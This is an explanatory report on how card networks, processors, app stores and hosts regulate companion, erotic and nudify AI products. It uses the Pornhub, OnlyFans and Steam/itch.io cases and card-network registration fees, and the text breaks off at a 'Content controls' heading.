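# Payment networks, app stores and hosts as regulators of companion and sexual AI

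## What are the intermediaries, and which AI products do they affect?

Companion and sexual AI are consumer products that run on generative artificial intelligence, software that produces text, speech, images or video on request. A companion AI is a chatbot designed for an ongoing friendly, romantic or sexual relationship with its user. Erotic AI produces sexual text, voice, images or video of fictional characters for adults. A nudify tool turns a photo of a real person into a fake nude or sexual image. Nearly all sellers of these products rely on banks and a card network to collect subscriptions, an app store to get onto most phones, and several technical suppliers to keep a website running. These companies are the intermediaries, and any of them can refuse to serve a seller. If enough of them refuse, a product that adults may lawfully buy becomes very hard to sell.

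### One card payment

Suppose a customer subscribes to a chatbot for $9.99 a month and enters a card number on the seller's payment page. A payment processor, a company such as Stripe or PayPal that handles payments for sellers, sends the card details to the acquirer, the bank that connects the seller to a card network. The acquirer sends the payment request over a network such as Visa or Mastercard to the issuing bank, which gave the customer the card. That bank checks the account for funds and signs of fraud, then sends its answer back along the same route.

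After a card payment is approved, clearing and settlement take one to three business days, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Credit Card Swipe Fees and Routing Restrictions* (2024). The acquirer generally credits the seller before the issuing bank has paid, in effect making the seller a short loan. The acquirer also bears the risk of chargebacks, in which a customer disputes a charge, the issuing bank takes the money back from the acquirer, and the acquirer tries to recover it from the seller. An acquirer that expects many disputes therefore holds part of the seller's revenue in reserve.

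Any one seller matters little to the network because the network's share of each payment is so small. At the PayPal rate quoted in a Congressional Research Service briefing, 49 cents plus 2.99 percent, the seller pays about 79 cents on the $9.99 payment and keeps $9.20. The issuing bank takes the largest share of an ordinary card fee. At the Visa rates for big retailers in the same briefing, it would get between 24 and 33 cents of this payment, and online sales usually cost a little more. A network charging its typical 0.14 percent would get 1.4 cents, and the remaining 45 to 55 cents or so would go to the processor and the acquirer. These figures are illustrative, since actual rates vary with the card and the seller, but the order of magnitude holds. A thousand subscribers to the chatbot bring the network about $14 a month.

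The seller has no contract with the network. A small seller usually signs up with a processor, which acts as an agent of the acquirer, and the acquirer is responsible to the network for both. Visa's standards for acquirers (2024) make them liable for the actions of their sellers and agents. The standards also require acquirers to have a contract in which the seller agrees to follow Visa's rules and recognises Visa's right to limit or end the agreement.

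| Party | Has contracts with | Whom it can cut off |
|---|---|---|
| Customer | Issuing bank, seller | The seller, by cancelling; can also dispute a charge |
| Issuing bank | Customer, card network | A customer, or a single payment |
| Card network | Issuing banks, acquirers | Any seller, through its acquirer |
| Acquirer | Card network, processor, seller | A seller or a processor |
| Processor | Acquirer, seller | A seller |
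| Seller | Processor or acquirer, customer | A customer |

Issuing banks have limited power over sellers. Visa tells cardholders on its public rules page that an issuer may not block every transaction from one type of merchant, with exceptions such as a local legal requirement or an immediate fraud threat. The network has power over sellers through the acquirer. If Visa bars a seller, the acquirer must stop processing the seller's Visa payments by the date Visa sets. If the acquirer ends the contract for cause, it must also add the seller to a list of terminated merchants, which other acquirers can check when the seller applies to them.

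It is less clear how closely a network checks what its sellers sell. According to Visa's *Combatting illegal activity*, an undated public statement, the company processes any legal transaction, does not moderate content and cannot see the specific goods in a sale. It asks for extra registration and monitoring for lawful trades with a higher risk of crime, including adult content. Yet the contract terms that Visa prescribes must also let an acquirer withdraw card acceptance for any activity that may harm the goodwill of the Visa system, which is a much wider ground than illegality. Acquirers must also classify types of business as permitted, restricted or prohibited according to their own appetite for risk. A processor can then add its own exclusions, so the seller is bound by the strictest list in the chain.

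These refusals differ in reach. A seller that loses its processor or acquirer can look for another, though replacing an acquirer is harder if the seller is on the terminated list. A network's refusal applies at every acquirer on that network. American Express and Discover also act as the issuing bank and the acquirer in their own systems, so one company makes every decision.

### How an app and a website depend on their suppliers

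An app developer signs an agreement with Apple or Google, submits the software and answers questions that the store uses to set an age rating. Staff and automated checks review the app. If it passes, the store publishes a listing, where most phone users would look for it. When a customer subscribes inside the app, the store usually charges the card itself, keeps a commission and pays the developer the rest. Apple's commission has long been 30 percent, or 15 percent for small developers, which leaves the developer $6.99 or $8.49 of a $9.99 subscription. The developer needs no acquirer for that sale, but it now depends on one company for both distribution and payment. The store can reject an update, raise the age rating, remove the listing or close the developer's account, which takes down all of the developer's apps. Some phones, in some countries, also allow alternative distribution, meaning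 installation from somewhere other than Apple's or Google's own store.

A website needs nobody's approval before launch, but it relies on many suppliers. Balkin (2018), in *Free Speech Is a Triangle*, an essay on who controls online speech, lists the main ones. Registrars sell the domain name, and registries run the top-level domains such as .com. Other firms translate the name into a machine's address or issue the certificates that browsers use to verify a site. Delivery networks such as Cloudflare and Akamai speed up traffic and absorb attacks. Hosting services such as Amazon Web Services run the servers. Balkin groups payment companies separately because they carry no traffic, but adds that many online enterprises "would be effectively impossible without them."

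An AI product has one more supplier, the company behind the model. If the seller pays for access to a closed model that runs on its maker's servers, the maker can close the account or change what the model will produce. The product stops working if the maker withdraws access, even if other hosts are willing to take it. The seller can instead download an open-weight model, whose files anyone can copy and run. Its maker may attach a licence but cannot switch the copy off, and a seller who loses a host can rent servers elsewhere and restore a backup.

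The suppliers also depend on one another. A hosting service or model-sharing site that takes cards is itself a seller with an acquirer, and may have to restrict its users to keep its card payments. A chatbot company can therefore lose a service because of a rule that its supplier must follow, though the company itself never agreed to it.

### Four classes of product

A single companion app may offer affectionate chat, explicit chat and explicit pictures. The law and the intermediaries treat these functions differently, so it makes sense to classify by function: romantic companions, erotic text or voice, erotic images and video of fictional people, and nudify tools.

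In the United States, the first three rest on the general law of sexual expression. The First Amendment protects sexual material for adults unless it is obscene. Under the Supreme Court's test in Miller v. California (1973), material is obscene if, taken as a whole, it appeals to prurient interest, depicts sexual conduct in a patently offensive way and lacks serious literary, artistic, political or scientific value. It is less settled whether a chatbot's output counts as speech. In May 2025, in a suit against the companion service Character.AI over a teenager's death, a federal judge in Florida declined to hold at that early stage that it does.

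Adults in the United States may lawfully subscribe to an AI romantic companion. New York and California regulate how operators run these services, including how they respond when a user expresses suicidal thoughts, but do not bar adults from buying them. In other countries, data protection law may be the obstacle. In 2023, Italy's data protection regulator ordered the maker of the companion app Replika to stop processing Italian users' data, citing risks to minors among its reasons.

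Erotic text and voice are legal for American adults unless they are obscene. The Supreme Court has held that words alone can be obscene, though prosecutions over text are rare. Chinese law, by contrast, bans the sale of pornography in writing as well as in pictures.

Erotic images and video of fictional people have the same basic status, but the rules on depicting children are stricter. US federal law punishes obscene images of minors even when the child depicted isn't real. About half the American states require pornographic websites to check visitors' ages, and the Supreme Court upheld Texas's requirement in June 2025. Britain also requires age checks, and it criminalizes possession of many kinds of sexual drawings of children. In Japan, sellers obscure genitals in pictures and video to comply with obscenity law.

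Nudify tools differ from other companion and sexual AI products because each use involves a real person, who often doesn't know about it. If that person did not agree, the output is nonconsensual intimate imagery, a term that covers both real and AI-made sexual images of identifiable people. *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (Ding, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) describes how the technology has advanced since DeepNude, a 2019 app with more than 95,000 active users. DeepNude could not undress men because it was trained only on pictures of women. A user with no technical skill can now turn a school yearbook photo into a fake nude within minutes.

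For an American adult, paying for such a tool is generally not an offence, but using it may be. The Take It Down Act of 2025 makes it a federal crime to publish intimate images of an identifiable person without consent, including AI-made ones, and requires platforms to remove them on request. Several states also punish creating the image. Ding and colleagues reviewed 63 state laws and found that they do not consistently define who counts as the creator when a model's maker, an app's operator and a user all contributed to the image. If the photo shows a child, the law on child sexual abuse material applies. Since 2024, South Korea has also punished people who buy, possess or watch sexual deepfakes, and the British government announced in December 2025 that it would outlaw the tools.

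The boundary of this class is hard to enforce because general-purpose products can do the same thing. In December 2025, people used Grok, the chatbot built into the social network X, to produce thousands of sexualised images of women and girls. Ding and colleagues map eleven kinds of technology behind such images, from training datasets and models to search engines, app stores and hosting, to show which companies could intervene. Payment processors are the only entry they list under monetisation.

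### Regulation through intermediaries

Legal scholars were studying this kind of control by the 1980s. In *Gatekeepers*, Kraakman (1986) asked when the law should hold people liable for misconduct that they neither commit nor mainly profit from, but might be able to prevent. He had in mind accountants and lawyers whose clients commit fraud. In his theory, a gatekeeper is someone whose support the wrongdoer needs, and gatekeeper liability penalises that person for not withholding it.

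Natasha Tusikov, a Canadian sociologist, applied the idea to the internet. In *Chokepoints*, her 2016 book on the policing of counterfeit goods, she treats revenue, access and marketplaces as the points where a few large firms can disable a website or cut off its income. Card networks and processors fit her revenue chokepoints, and app stores fit her marketplace chokepoints. Hosts and domain companies fit best under access, where her main case was search engines. Through interviews with officials, companies and campaigners, she found informal agreements being used in place of statutes. Bannerman (2019), reviewing the book, reports that many intermediaries were reluctant at first and cooperated under threat of legal action.

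Balkin distinguishes two kinds of control that such cases often mix. When a state pressures an infrastructure company to control other people's speech, he calls it "new-school" speech regulation, while the old-school kind punishes the speaker. When a company sets and enforces its own rules, he calls it private governance. Regulation through intermediaries covers both, because in each case a company controls what sellers who need its service may offer. Balkin also predicts that a company that risks punishment for a stranger's speech will block too much, since it loses little money by turning away a few customers and could lose a great deal through repeated liability. A payment network, for example, might earn only 1.4 cents a month from a chatbot subscriber.

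Kraakman did not think gatekeeping would work everywhere. Zittrain (2006), in *A History of Online Gatekeeping*, sets out his four criteria for deciding when the law should compel it:

1. The misconduct is serious, and the penalties that the state can practicably impose on wrongdoers do not deter it.
2. Gatekeepers lack sufficient private reasons to stop it themselves.
3. Gatekeepers can and will prevent it reliably, whatever the wrongdoers prefer and whatever alternatives the market offers them.
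4. Legal rules can induce gatekeepers to detect it at reasonable cost.

To these Kraakman added the costs that gatekeeping imposes on innocent third parties, which here would include lawful sellers and their adult customers.

The criteria concern duties imposed by law, so they need some care when applied to an intermediary that acts on its own initiative. Nudify tools fit them most easily, because the misconduct is plain and the user who commits it is hard to find. In the other three classes, an adult who buys from a lawful seller commits no misconduct for a gatekeeper to prevent, so the criteria apply only where children get access or the material is illegal. The assumption that gatekeepers lack private incentives to act may also be the reverse of the truth for a card network that earns very little from a seller and fears for its reputation.

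Reliability and detection are questions of fact. Reliability depends on displacement, the movement of sellers or customers to another channel after one refuses them. The cost of detection depends on what the gatekeeper can see. A card network sorts sellers by merchant category code, a four-digit number for the type of business (5967 is adult content), so it can't tell a nudify service registered as a photo editor from any other photo editor unless someone opens the service's website. Kraakman distinguishes bouncers, which turn parties away on simple criteria, from chaperones, which monitor a client through a close and continuing relationship, a distinction Zittrain also reports. A card network that sorts by category code acts as a bouncer. An app store that reviews each update is closer to a chaperone, and its reviews cost more but reveal more.

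Some AI products can run without any intermediary. Once the files are downloaded, an open-weight image model can run on a home computer without a subscription, host or app store, so companies in the payment chain have no service left to refuse. Zittrain described the same difficulty in file sharing, where newer peer-to-peer software had removed the central services that courts could hold responsible and shut down. He expected regulators to turn to the software's developers instead.

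## How did payment companies come to restrict adult content?

Card networks refused some sellers of sexual material before generative AI existed. In 2015 Visa and Mastercard stopped serving Backpage, a classified-advertising site known for sex ads, after an Illinois sheriff wrote to them. Most later restrictions resulted from a few public scandals. The early scandals concerned crimes against real people, but by 2025 the dispute had extended to games about fictional characters.

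### Pornhub, December 2020

Pornhub was a free video site where anyone could upload videos. It reported 42 billion visits in 2019. It earned most of its money from advertising, but customers also used cards to buy premium subscriptions and clips that performers sold.

Campaigners had been pressing the card networks for months. The National Center on Sexual Exploitation (NCOSE), an American group that opposes pornography, met Visa and Mastercard in 2020 and asked them to stop serving Pornhub. Another group, Exodus Cry, helped the TraffickingHub campaign collect two million signatures to shut the site down. The networks kept processing payments until the New York Times columnist Nicholas Kristof published an investigation on 4 December, alleging that the site showed rape, sex with minors and videos recorded without consent.

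Six days later, both networks stopped card payments on Pornhub. Mastercard ended them after its own investigation confirmed unlawful conduct, while Visa suspended them before finishing its inquiry, according to *Visa, Mastercard won't allow charges for services on Pornhub* (2020), an Associated Press report published by Fortune. Pornhub said the news was crushing for the hundreds of thousands of models who earned a living through the site.

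On 14 December Pornhub took down every video whose uploader it had not verified. Press counts showed a drop from roughly 13 million videos to 3 million. The company had promised to stop new uploads by unverified users two days before the card networks acted, so the newspaper deserves part of the credit for the change. But Pornhub removed the old videos en masse only after the networks blocked card payments. Because it chose which videos to remove by whether the uploader was verified, it removed lawful amateur videos along with criminal ones.

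Visa soon restored payments to some of the owner's other sites, which carried professional studio productions. Pornhub was still cut off in July 2025, according to PC Gamer's *Valve confirms credit card companies pressured it to delist certain adult games*. In July 2026, a federal judge ruled that Visa must face new claims that it profited from child sexual abuse material on Pornhub, McGrady reported in *Court* (2026).

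Payment Expert's *Why payments firms are being pulled into AI accountability debates* describes the Pornhub decision as the first time major networks in effect made an editorial judgment about a legal business. That is doubtful, because they had already cut off Backpage. But Pornhub was much larger, and campaigners have cited the decision as a precedent ever since.

### OnlyFans, August 2021

OnlyFans lets performers sell subscriptions to their own pictures and videos, many of them sexual. On 19 August 2021 it announced that it would ban sexually explicit content from 1 October but still allow some nudity. The company blamed "banking partners and payment providers," as quoted in TechCrunch's *Itch.io is the latest marketplace to crack down on adult games*.

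Tim Stokely, the founder, told the Financial Times that the Bank of New York Mellon had been rejecting transfers connected with the company, which made it hard to pay performers. He said that Mastercard's new rules for adult sites, due to take effect that October, had played no part. By his account, the pressure came from ordinary banks that moved money to performers. A subscription site can fail if it cannot collect money from fans or cannot pay performers.

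Outside criticism was also growing. On the day of the announcement, the BBC published an investigation into how the site handled illegal videos. The banks did not publicly explain their decisions, so outsiders can't tell how much the criticism influenced them.

Performers protested, and on 25 August OnlyFans dropped the planned ban before it took effect, saying that its banking partners had given it assurances. Pornhub earned most of its money from advertising, but OnlyFans depended on fans' subscription payments, so OnlyFans had a stronger reason to keep negotiating with its banks.

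### Steam and itch.io, July 2025

Steam, run by the American company Valve, is the largest store for PC games. It allows sexual games but bars explicit content featuring real people, so the 2025 dispute concerned drawings and animation. The dispute started with *No Mercy*, a game in which the player takes the role of a man who rapes women in his family.

In March 2025 a player alerted Collective Shout, an Australian group that campaigns against the sexualisation of women and girls, to a game on Steam. NCOSE's *Hundreds of Rape and Incest Games Removed from Steam*, which gives the campaigners' side, reports that supporters sent Steam 3,463 emails and 70,000 people signed a petition, but Steam did not respond. The developer withdrew the game on 11 April, and itch.io, a smaller marketplace that had carried it briefly, banned it the same month.

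Collective Shout then looked for similar games on Steam and counted almost 500 tagged "rape" or "incest". On 26 May it began directing its complaints to payment companies, and by its own count 1,067 people wrote or called. On 11 July it published an open letter asking PayPal, Visa, Mastercard, Discover, Paysafe and the Japanese card network JCB to stop processing payments on platforms that hosted such games.

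The count of 500 games was weak evidence. 404 Media's *The Anti-Porn Crusade That Censored Steam and Itch.io Started 30 Years Ago* points out that players assign Steam's tags, sometimes as a joke. Collective Shout did not give 404 Media a list of the games or say whether its staff had played them. NCOSE, which had signed the letter, referred questions about the material to Collective Shout.

On 15 July, four days after the letter, Valve added a rule against content that might violate the standards of its payment processors, their card networks and banks, or internet network providers, and began removing games. It explained that losing a payment method would stop customers from buying anything else on Steam. Developers of the removed games received a credit towards listing another game.

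Nobody has published an exact count of the games removed from Steam. PC Gamer's *Australian anti-porn group claims responsibility for Steam's new censorship rules* found 456 entries in a public database of changes to Steam's catalogue. Many of these were duplicates, add-ons or unrelated games, so the true count was well below 456.

At least one bank acted before the open letter. In early July PayPal told Valve that its acquirer, the bank handling its Steam payments in certain currencies, was ending them immediately. Kotaku's *Valve Blames 'NSFW' Crackdown* (2025) reported that PayPal then worked on Steam in only six currencies, so customers in countries such as Norway, Mexico and the Philippines could not use it even for ordinary games. Valve confirmed that the reason was content on Steam. The open letter therefore cannot have caused this refusal, though the emails that started in May might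 have. The bank, whose contract covered Steam's payments as a whole, stopped all of them over a small part of the catalogue.

itch.io went much further than Steam. On 23 July it hid all its adult pages, about 20,000 by NCOSE's count, from search and browsing, without warning their creators. In *Update on NSFW content* (2025) the company explained that Steam approves every product page before publication and could pick out particular games. Anyone can publish on itch.io, which had more than two million pages, and it did not trust creators' own tags enough to search by them. It also said that as a small company it had little ability to push back. Losing PayPal would have prevented it from paying many of its creators, including those who made nothing sexual.

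On 31 July, itch.io began listing free adult pages again, eight days after hiding them. Buyers kept the games they already owned. Paid pages were to return more slowly, and the company suspended Stripe payments for adult content while it looked for other processors. It also removed some pages permanently. According to PC Gamer's *Free adult NSFW content returns to Itch.io*, Stripe had told the founder, Leaf Corcoran, that it could not support content "designed for sexual gratification", though people could easily disagree about which games that covers.

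GamesMarket's *Pressure continues* reported that Steam later began refusing Early Access, its programme for selling games still in development, to games with "mature themes". Valve gave no reason. GamesMarket assumed that payment processors disliked games whose content could change after approval, which is plausible but unconfirmed.

### Who decided?

In the following weeks, none of the companies involved accepted responsibility. On 1 August, in *Clarifying recent headlines on gaming content* (2025), Mastercard said that it had not evaluated any game or required restrictions on game sites, and that it allowed all lawful purchases. Valve replied the same day in a statement to GamingOnLinux, published in *Mastercard release a statement about game stores, payment processors and adult content* (2025). It said that Mastercard had refused to talk to it directly and had instead communicated with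 processors and their acquirers. Valve said it had told the processors that Steam aimed to carry any game that was legal to distribute, but they rejected that policy, citing Mastercard rule 5.12.7 and the risk to Mastercard's brand. Stripe told Corcoran that its banking partners would not let it support explicit content, even though card networks generally allow such content from registered sellers, according to GamingOnLinux's *itch.io to reindex free adult content* (2025).

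These statements can all be true, though they sound contradictory, because of how the contracts work. Mastercard writes one set of rules for every bank on its network, and rule 5.12.7 covers sales that could harm its brand as well as illegal ones. The acquirer, which answers to Mastercard for its sellers, cannot be sure in advance what Mastercard will find offensive, so it is safest to read the rule broadly and tell the processor to do the same. The processor then passes the demand to Valve, citing the rule by number, even if nobody at Mastercard has looked at a game.

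Stripe could have restricted adult content without any instruction from a card network, because its banks can set stricter limits than the network does, and Stripe must accept those limits to keep the banks' services.

Mastercard's claim that it evaluated no game is plausible, but its claim that it allows all lawful purchases is harder to reconcile with a rule that also covers lawful sales. Valve also said that Mastercard communicated with the processors and acquirers, which Mastercard's statement did not address. Those messages are not public. They could have been general reminders to follow the rules or something close to an instruction about Steam, and Mastercard would be much more responsible in the second case.

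The arrangement also makes the restrictions hard to appeal. Valve could argue only with the processors, which had not written the rule. Creators on itch.io were a step further removed because they had no contract with the banks whose limits applied to them.

### The campaigners and their opponents

Some of the same groups are behind these campaigns. NCOSE, once called Morality in Media, has pressed payment companies for years to stop serving adult creators, and also lobbies for laws requiring pornographic sites to check users' ages. Exodus Cry wants to end the commercial sex industry. Representatives of both signed Collective Shout's letter in 2025, five years after their organisations campaigned against Pornhub.

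Melinda Tankard Reist, who calls herself a pro-life feminist, co-founded Collective Shout in 2009. Its earlier targets included rappers' concert tours and the sale of *Grand Theft Auto V* at two Australian chain stores. PC Gamer's *'Legality is not the defining factor'* quotes the group's campaigns manager, Caitlin Roper, as saying that it chooses targets by evidence of harm to women and girls and objects to some legal depictions. She called the loss of rape games a minor inconvenience and blamed Steam and itch.io for not moderating properly.

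NCOSE's case for harm rests partly on a study that followed adolescents over time and found that those who viewed violent pornography were about six times as likely to become sexually aggressive. It also cites an experiment in which men who played games with violence against women became more accepting of myths about rape. The first result is a correlation, so it cannot show that the pornography caused the aggression. The experiment gives better evidence about cause, but it measured attitudes, and neither study tested what happens when a shop stops selling a game.

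Campaigners need few resources for this method. They complain to the platform, and if it does nothing, they take the complaint to companies that provide it with services, adding publicity and signatures from allied groups. Those companies have little to lose by agreeing. A petition with 70,000 signatures had not persuaded Steam to act, but a bank that earned very little from sexual games could threaten all of Steam's sales.

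Players and developers copied the method, phoning Visa, Mastercard, PayPal and Stripe to complain about the removals. One man quoted in Techdirt's *Credit Card Companies Fielding A Ton Of Complaints Over NSFW Games* spent about 18 minutes on his first call and lodged a formal complaint with the wrong department. Gamepressure's *itch.io forced to „deindex" NSFW games after pressure from payment processors* reported that a petition asking payment companies to stop censoring lawful fiction had passed 50,000 signatures. The digital-rights group Fight for the Future argued in *Don't Let MasterCard and Visa Censor Games* that the removals fell heavily on LGBTQ+ content and independent developers. One such developer, who uses the name Boarlord, told 404 Media that many trans and queer people relied on itch.io earnings for some or all of their income.

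Trade bodies also objected. According to JikGuard's *Valve pushes back after Mastercard denies quashing adult content on game platforms* (2025), the International Game Developers Association spoke of "creative suppression", and the German games association said that payment companies should not impose limits stricter than the law. NCOSE agreed with critics that Steam's new rule was too vague, but it wanted a clearer rule that would also exclude games based on sexually explicit content, whether or not they involved abuse.

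Some opponents sent Collective Shout's staff death and rape threats, including threats against their children. The abuse did not help the opponents' argument about payments, and NCOSE cited it as evidence that such games contribute to aggression.

The protest achieved less than the original campaign had. Mastercard responded with its public denial, which announced no change to its rules. The campaign needed only to make payment companies nervous about leaving Steam and itch.io as they were, while the protesters had to persuade them to accept a risk for customers who brought them hardly any revenue.

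### What sets off a refusal

| Case | What the complaint was about | Who applied the pressure | What the platform did | What came back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pornhub, 2020 | Rape, child abuse and videos without consent | Mastercard and Visa | Took down all videos from unverified uploaders, 10 days after the newspaper article | Card payments on some sister sites, but not on Pornhub |
| OnlyFans, 2021 | Banks gave no public reason | Banks that handled payouts | Announced a ban on explicit content | Everything; it dropped the ban after 6 days |
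| Steam, 2025 | Rape and incest themes in games | Processors and acquirers | Began removing games 4 days after the open letter | Developers received credits for other games |
| itch.io, 2025 | The same themes | Scrutiny from Stripe and PayPal | Hid all adult pages 12 days after the letter | Free pages after 8 days; paid pages more slowly |

No court order triggered the restrictions in any of these cases. The Pornhub case most resembles ordinary law enforcement, because Mastercard said it had confirmed unlawful conduct. The allegations against the games concerned their themes. Fiction with such themes is generally lawful for American adults, although some countries, including Australia, can refuse it the classification it needs to be sold.

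Publicity seems to matter more than the number of complaints. A petition with two million signatures did not lead the networks to stop serving Pornhub, but they stopped within a week of a newspaper investigation. That investigation also reported detailed allegations of serious crime, so we cannot infer from these cases how a network would have responded to equal publicity about lawful material. With Steam, a payment company had already acted before the open letter drew wider attention.

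There is better evidence that payment rules are routinely stricter than the law. *Controlling the keys to the Golden City* (2026), a study of webcam and fan-subscription sites, draws on 16 expert interviews, fieldwork at three industry conferences and a reading of the sites' rules. It found that Visa's and Mastercard's requirements exclude more than the law does, and that processors enforce these requirements and sites then adopt them. It attributes this to the card companies' concern for their brands and commercial interests. Interviewees from the industry may overstate its grievances, but the comparison of written rules with the law does not depend on the interviews.

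The platforms then removed more than the campaigners had asked for. They had to satisfy an unclear standard quickly, and sorting by a crude feature, such as an unverified uploader or an adult label, was easier than judging each work. itch.io could not check 20,000 pages in a few days, so it also hid games with no connection to rape or incest. 404 Media's *Credit Card Companies Are Hurting the Future of Video Games* called these works collateral damage. Checking each item is harder still for a chatbot or image generator, which can produce new material at every request. Civitai, a site for sharing AI image models, had lost its card processor two months before itch.io hid the games.

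The pressure on fiction continued in September 2026, when pixivFANBOX, a Japanese service where fans pay artists a monthly subscription, suspended sexual and violent fiction, citing payment processors' concerns. The suspensions affected even posts that were years old (Amber V, *Japanese artists on pixivFANBOX face suspensions of sexual and violent fiction*, 2026).

### The vote at Visa

Campaigners have also tried to influence payment companies as shareholders. Oklahoma's tobacco settlement endowment trust, supported by the advocacy group Bowyer Research, submitted a proposal for Visa's annual meeting on 27 January 2026. It asked Visa to publish a report for shareholders, leaving out confidential information, on how it manages the risk that its products help to sell deepfakes, particularly ones that exploit children. PRI's *Report on Online Sexual Exploitation at VISA INC*, an entry in an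 investor network's database, has the full text of the proposal.

The sponsors appealed to Visa's interests as much as to morality. They valued the brand at more than $160 billion and said that a scandal could damage it. They also complained that people could still use Visa cards to buy AI-generated pornography through "hidden link" services. The proposal did not define the term, but in other online trades it usually means a listing for something harmless that delivers something else. A network that sorts sellers by type of business would have trouble detecting such a sale.

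The request concerned deepfakes, but the supporting statement referred more broadly to payments for AI-generated pornography. That phrase includes sexual images of fictional adults, which are generally lawful. The campaign against Steam similarly began with objections to abuse and widened to include material that is not abuse.

Todd Russ, Oklahoma's state treasurer, presented the case for the proposal at the meeting. According to the transcript, Visa's *Annual General Meeting* (2026), he said Visa had told the sponsors that it does not make moral judgments in its corporate policies. He argued that leaving the loopholes open was itself a moral judgment, and pointed out that Visa had suspended Pornhub over similar concerns. Visa's general counsel answered that the company strictly prohibits illegal activity on its network and already monitors the risk. The board unanimously recommended voting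 against the proposal.

Shareholders rejected the proposal, as the board had recommended. Visa's *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026) gives the final count as 104.2 million votes for (7.98 percent) and 1.18 billion against (90.77 percent), with the rest abstaining. PRI's figure of 8.09 percent leaves out the abstentions. At the same meeting, a proposal to let shareholders act by written consent won about 33 percent, and one for a report on the returns from Visa's inclusion programmes won less than 1 percent. The vote was about publishing a report, so it is poor evidence of what shareholders think Visa should do about deepfakes. The proposal did pass the 5 percent threshold that American securities rules then set for resubmitting a proposal after a single vote.

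## What do card-network rules demand of a seller of sexual AI?

Visa and Mastercard wrote their adult-content rules mostly for websites that show real performers, and have since extended them to AI by adding a few phrases. A new seller might be a small company that charges $9.99 a month for an erotic chatbot that can also generate explicit pictures. It encounters the rules in a set order, starting with the four-digit code on its account and ending, in the worst case, with its placement on the list of terminated merchants.

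### The category code

The acquirer gives the seller its merchant category code. The code for adult content is 5967, officially titled direct marketing by inbound teleservices. Visa's manual on merchant data lists website subscriptions, video streaming and "audio-text" (paid telephone entertainment) among the services the code covers. Feebeck (2026), in *What You Need to Know about VIRP Updates*, reports that Visa now also requires the code for AI-generated adult content, under standards it began enforcing in late 2025. Feebeck writes for LegitScript, a company that checks sellers' websites for banks and processors.

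A seller's merchant category code determines which banks may serve it and what each payment costs, so some sellers try to pass as another kind of business. LegitScript reports any adult content sold without code 5967 as a violation of Visa's programme. One seller in Feebeck's article offered "custom adult content" under a different code.

A companion app that offers only affection is harder to classify. Visa requires another code, 7273, for dating, escort and matchmaking services, but a chatbot doesn't introduce people to each other, so an ordinary software code seems a better fit. Adding an explicit mode probably moves the account to 5967, because LegitScript reports all adult content that lacks that code and Feebeck mentions no minimum share of such content. The company might be able to keep the rest of its business out of 5967 by selling the explicit mode from a separate website with a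 separate account, since the networks register web addresses as well as companies.

### A bank willing to register the seller

Stripe, which many online businesses would try first, would reject a seller of sexual AI because it excludes content made for sexual gratification, as itch.io learned in 2025. Neither Stripe nor Adyen, a large Dutch processor, accepts adult sites where users upload material or perform live. A seller that gets in under a general merchant code tends to lose the account once monitoring or a content review exposes the product, and then has to find a specialist processor. One such processor, CentroBill, lists AI among the sectors it serves, alongside adult entertainment and gambling, in its notice *Mastercard MMP 2026*.

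A specialist still needs an acquirer, and the acquirer needs permission from the networks. Visa's (2023) guide to its Integrity Risk Program puts adult content in the top of three risk tiers, with dating, gambling and pharmacies, because illegal activity in these categories could seriously harm people's health or safety. An acquirer needs separate approval for each top-tier category, so one that Visa has cleared only for gambling may not solicit adult sellers. Visa also reviews the acquirer's finances and controls, and the acquirer must assess its own controls every year.

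Under Mastercard's *New and Updated Specialty Merchant Registration Program Fees* (2025), acquiring banks in the United States and several other regions have paid $50,000 a year since May 2026 for a licence to serve its high-risk categories. That comes to $100 per seller for a bank with 500 such sellers and $2,500 for a bank with 20. A bank that doesn't buy the licence must drop every seller in those categories. The fee will probably concentrate the business in fewer banks, which would make a refusal by any one of them more serious for a seller.

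The acquirer then investigates and registers the seller. For Visa, it must certify that the seller passed the review, list the seller's web addresses before the first payment and renew the certification every year. For Mastercard, it must supply the owners' names, addresses, tax numbers and earlier business relationships, along with a detailed description of the product. An acquirer that does not register the seller with Mastercard risks a penalty of up to $10,000. If it ignores a notice to register the seller, further penalties rise to $25,000 a month.

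The acquirer also affirms to Mastercard that the seller operates only where the acquirer has confirmed that the activity is legal. This is demanding for a product sold worldwide, because an image that is legal to buy in the United States could be a crime to possess in Britain. The seller therefore has to know where each customer is and adjust what the model generates.

### What registration costs

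*Visa Integrity Risk Program (VIRP)*, a guide from CCBill, another specialist processor, reports that Visa raised its registration fee from $500 to $950 in April 2024. Visa also began charging 10 cents plus 0.10 percent on each payment under code 5967. CCBill calls the $950 an initial fee, but CommerceGate (2023) reported that the earlier $500 fee was charged again each year, so it is reasonable to treat the $950 as annual too.

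With 50 subscribers at $9.99 a month, the seller takes in $5,994 a year and pays $1,016 in these Visa fees alone, or 17 percent of revenue. With 1,000 subscribers, the share falls to 1.9 percent. In 2026 Mastercard doubled its yearly registration fee to $1,000 and began charging 2 cents plus 0.10 percent on each payment. TabaPay's *New Mastercard Specialty Merchant Fees*, an American processor's notice to its clients, confirms that the per-payment charges are new and gives 24 July 2026 as their start date for most American categories.

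| Subscribers | Yearly revenue | Visa only | Visa and Mastercard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | $5,994 | $1,016 (17.0%) | $1,992 (33.2%) |
| 200 | $23,976 | $1,214 (5.1%) | $2,118 (8.8%) |
| 1,000 | $119,880 | $2,270 (1.9%) | $2,790 (2.3%) |
| 10,000 | $1,198,800 | $14,149 (1.2%) | $10,349 (0.9%) |

The last column assumes that customers split evenly between the two networks. All the figures use American rates and assume that the acquirer passes on every fee. The seller also pays ordinary processing charges and perhaps part of the cost of the bank's licence.

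A hobbyist with 50 subscribers would lose a third of revenue to the fees before paying for the model or the server, while a company with 10,000 would hardly notice them. Billing each subscriber the same $119.88 once a year would help a little, cutting Visa's surcharge from $1.32 to 22 cents, but the registration fee would stay the same.

Rates vary by region. Visa's fixed charge in Europe is 2 cents, according to G2 Risk Solutions' *Visa Integrity Risk Program* (2025). For Latin America, *Fall 2026 Card Brand Updates*, a notice from the large processor Fiserv, lists 10 cents in its English text and 2 cents in its Spanish text. Mastercard's new charges took effect in the European Union in September 2026 and will take effect in Japan in 2029, according to PayPal's *Fall 2026 Release*.

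The surcharge also means the network earns more from an adult seller. Visa collects about 11 cents more on each $9.99 payment under code 5967, so a thousand subscribers would bring it about $124 a month instead of $14, which is still trivial compared with the cost of a scandal.

### Content controls

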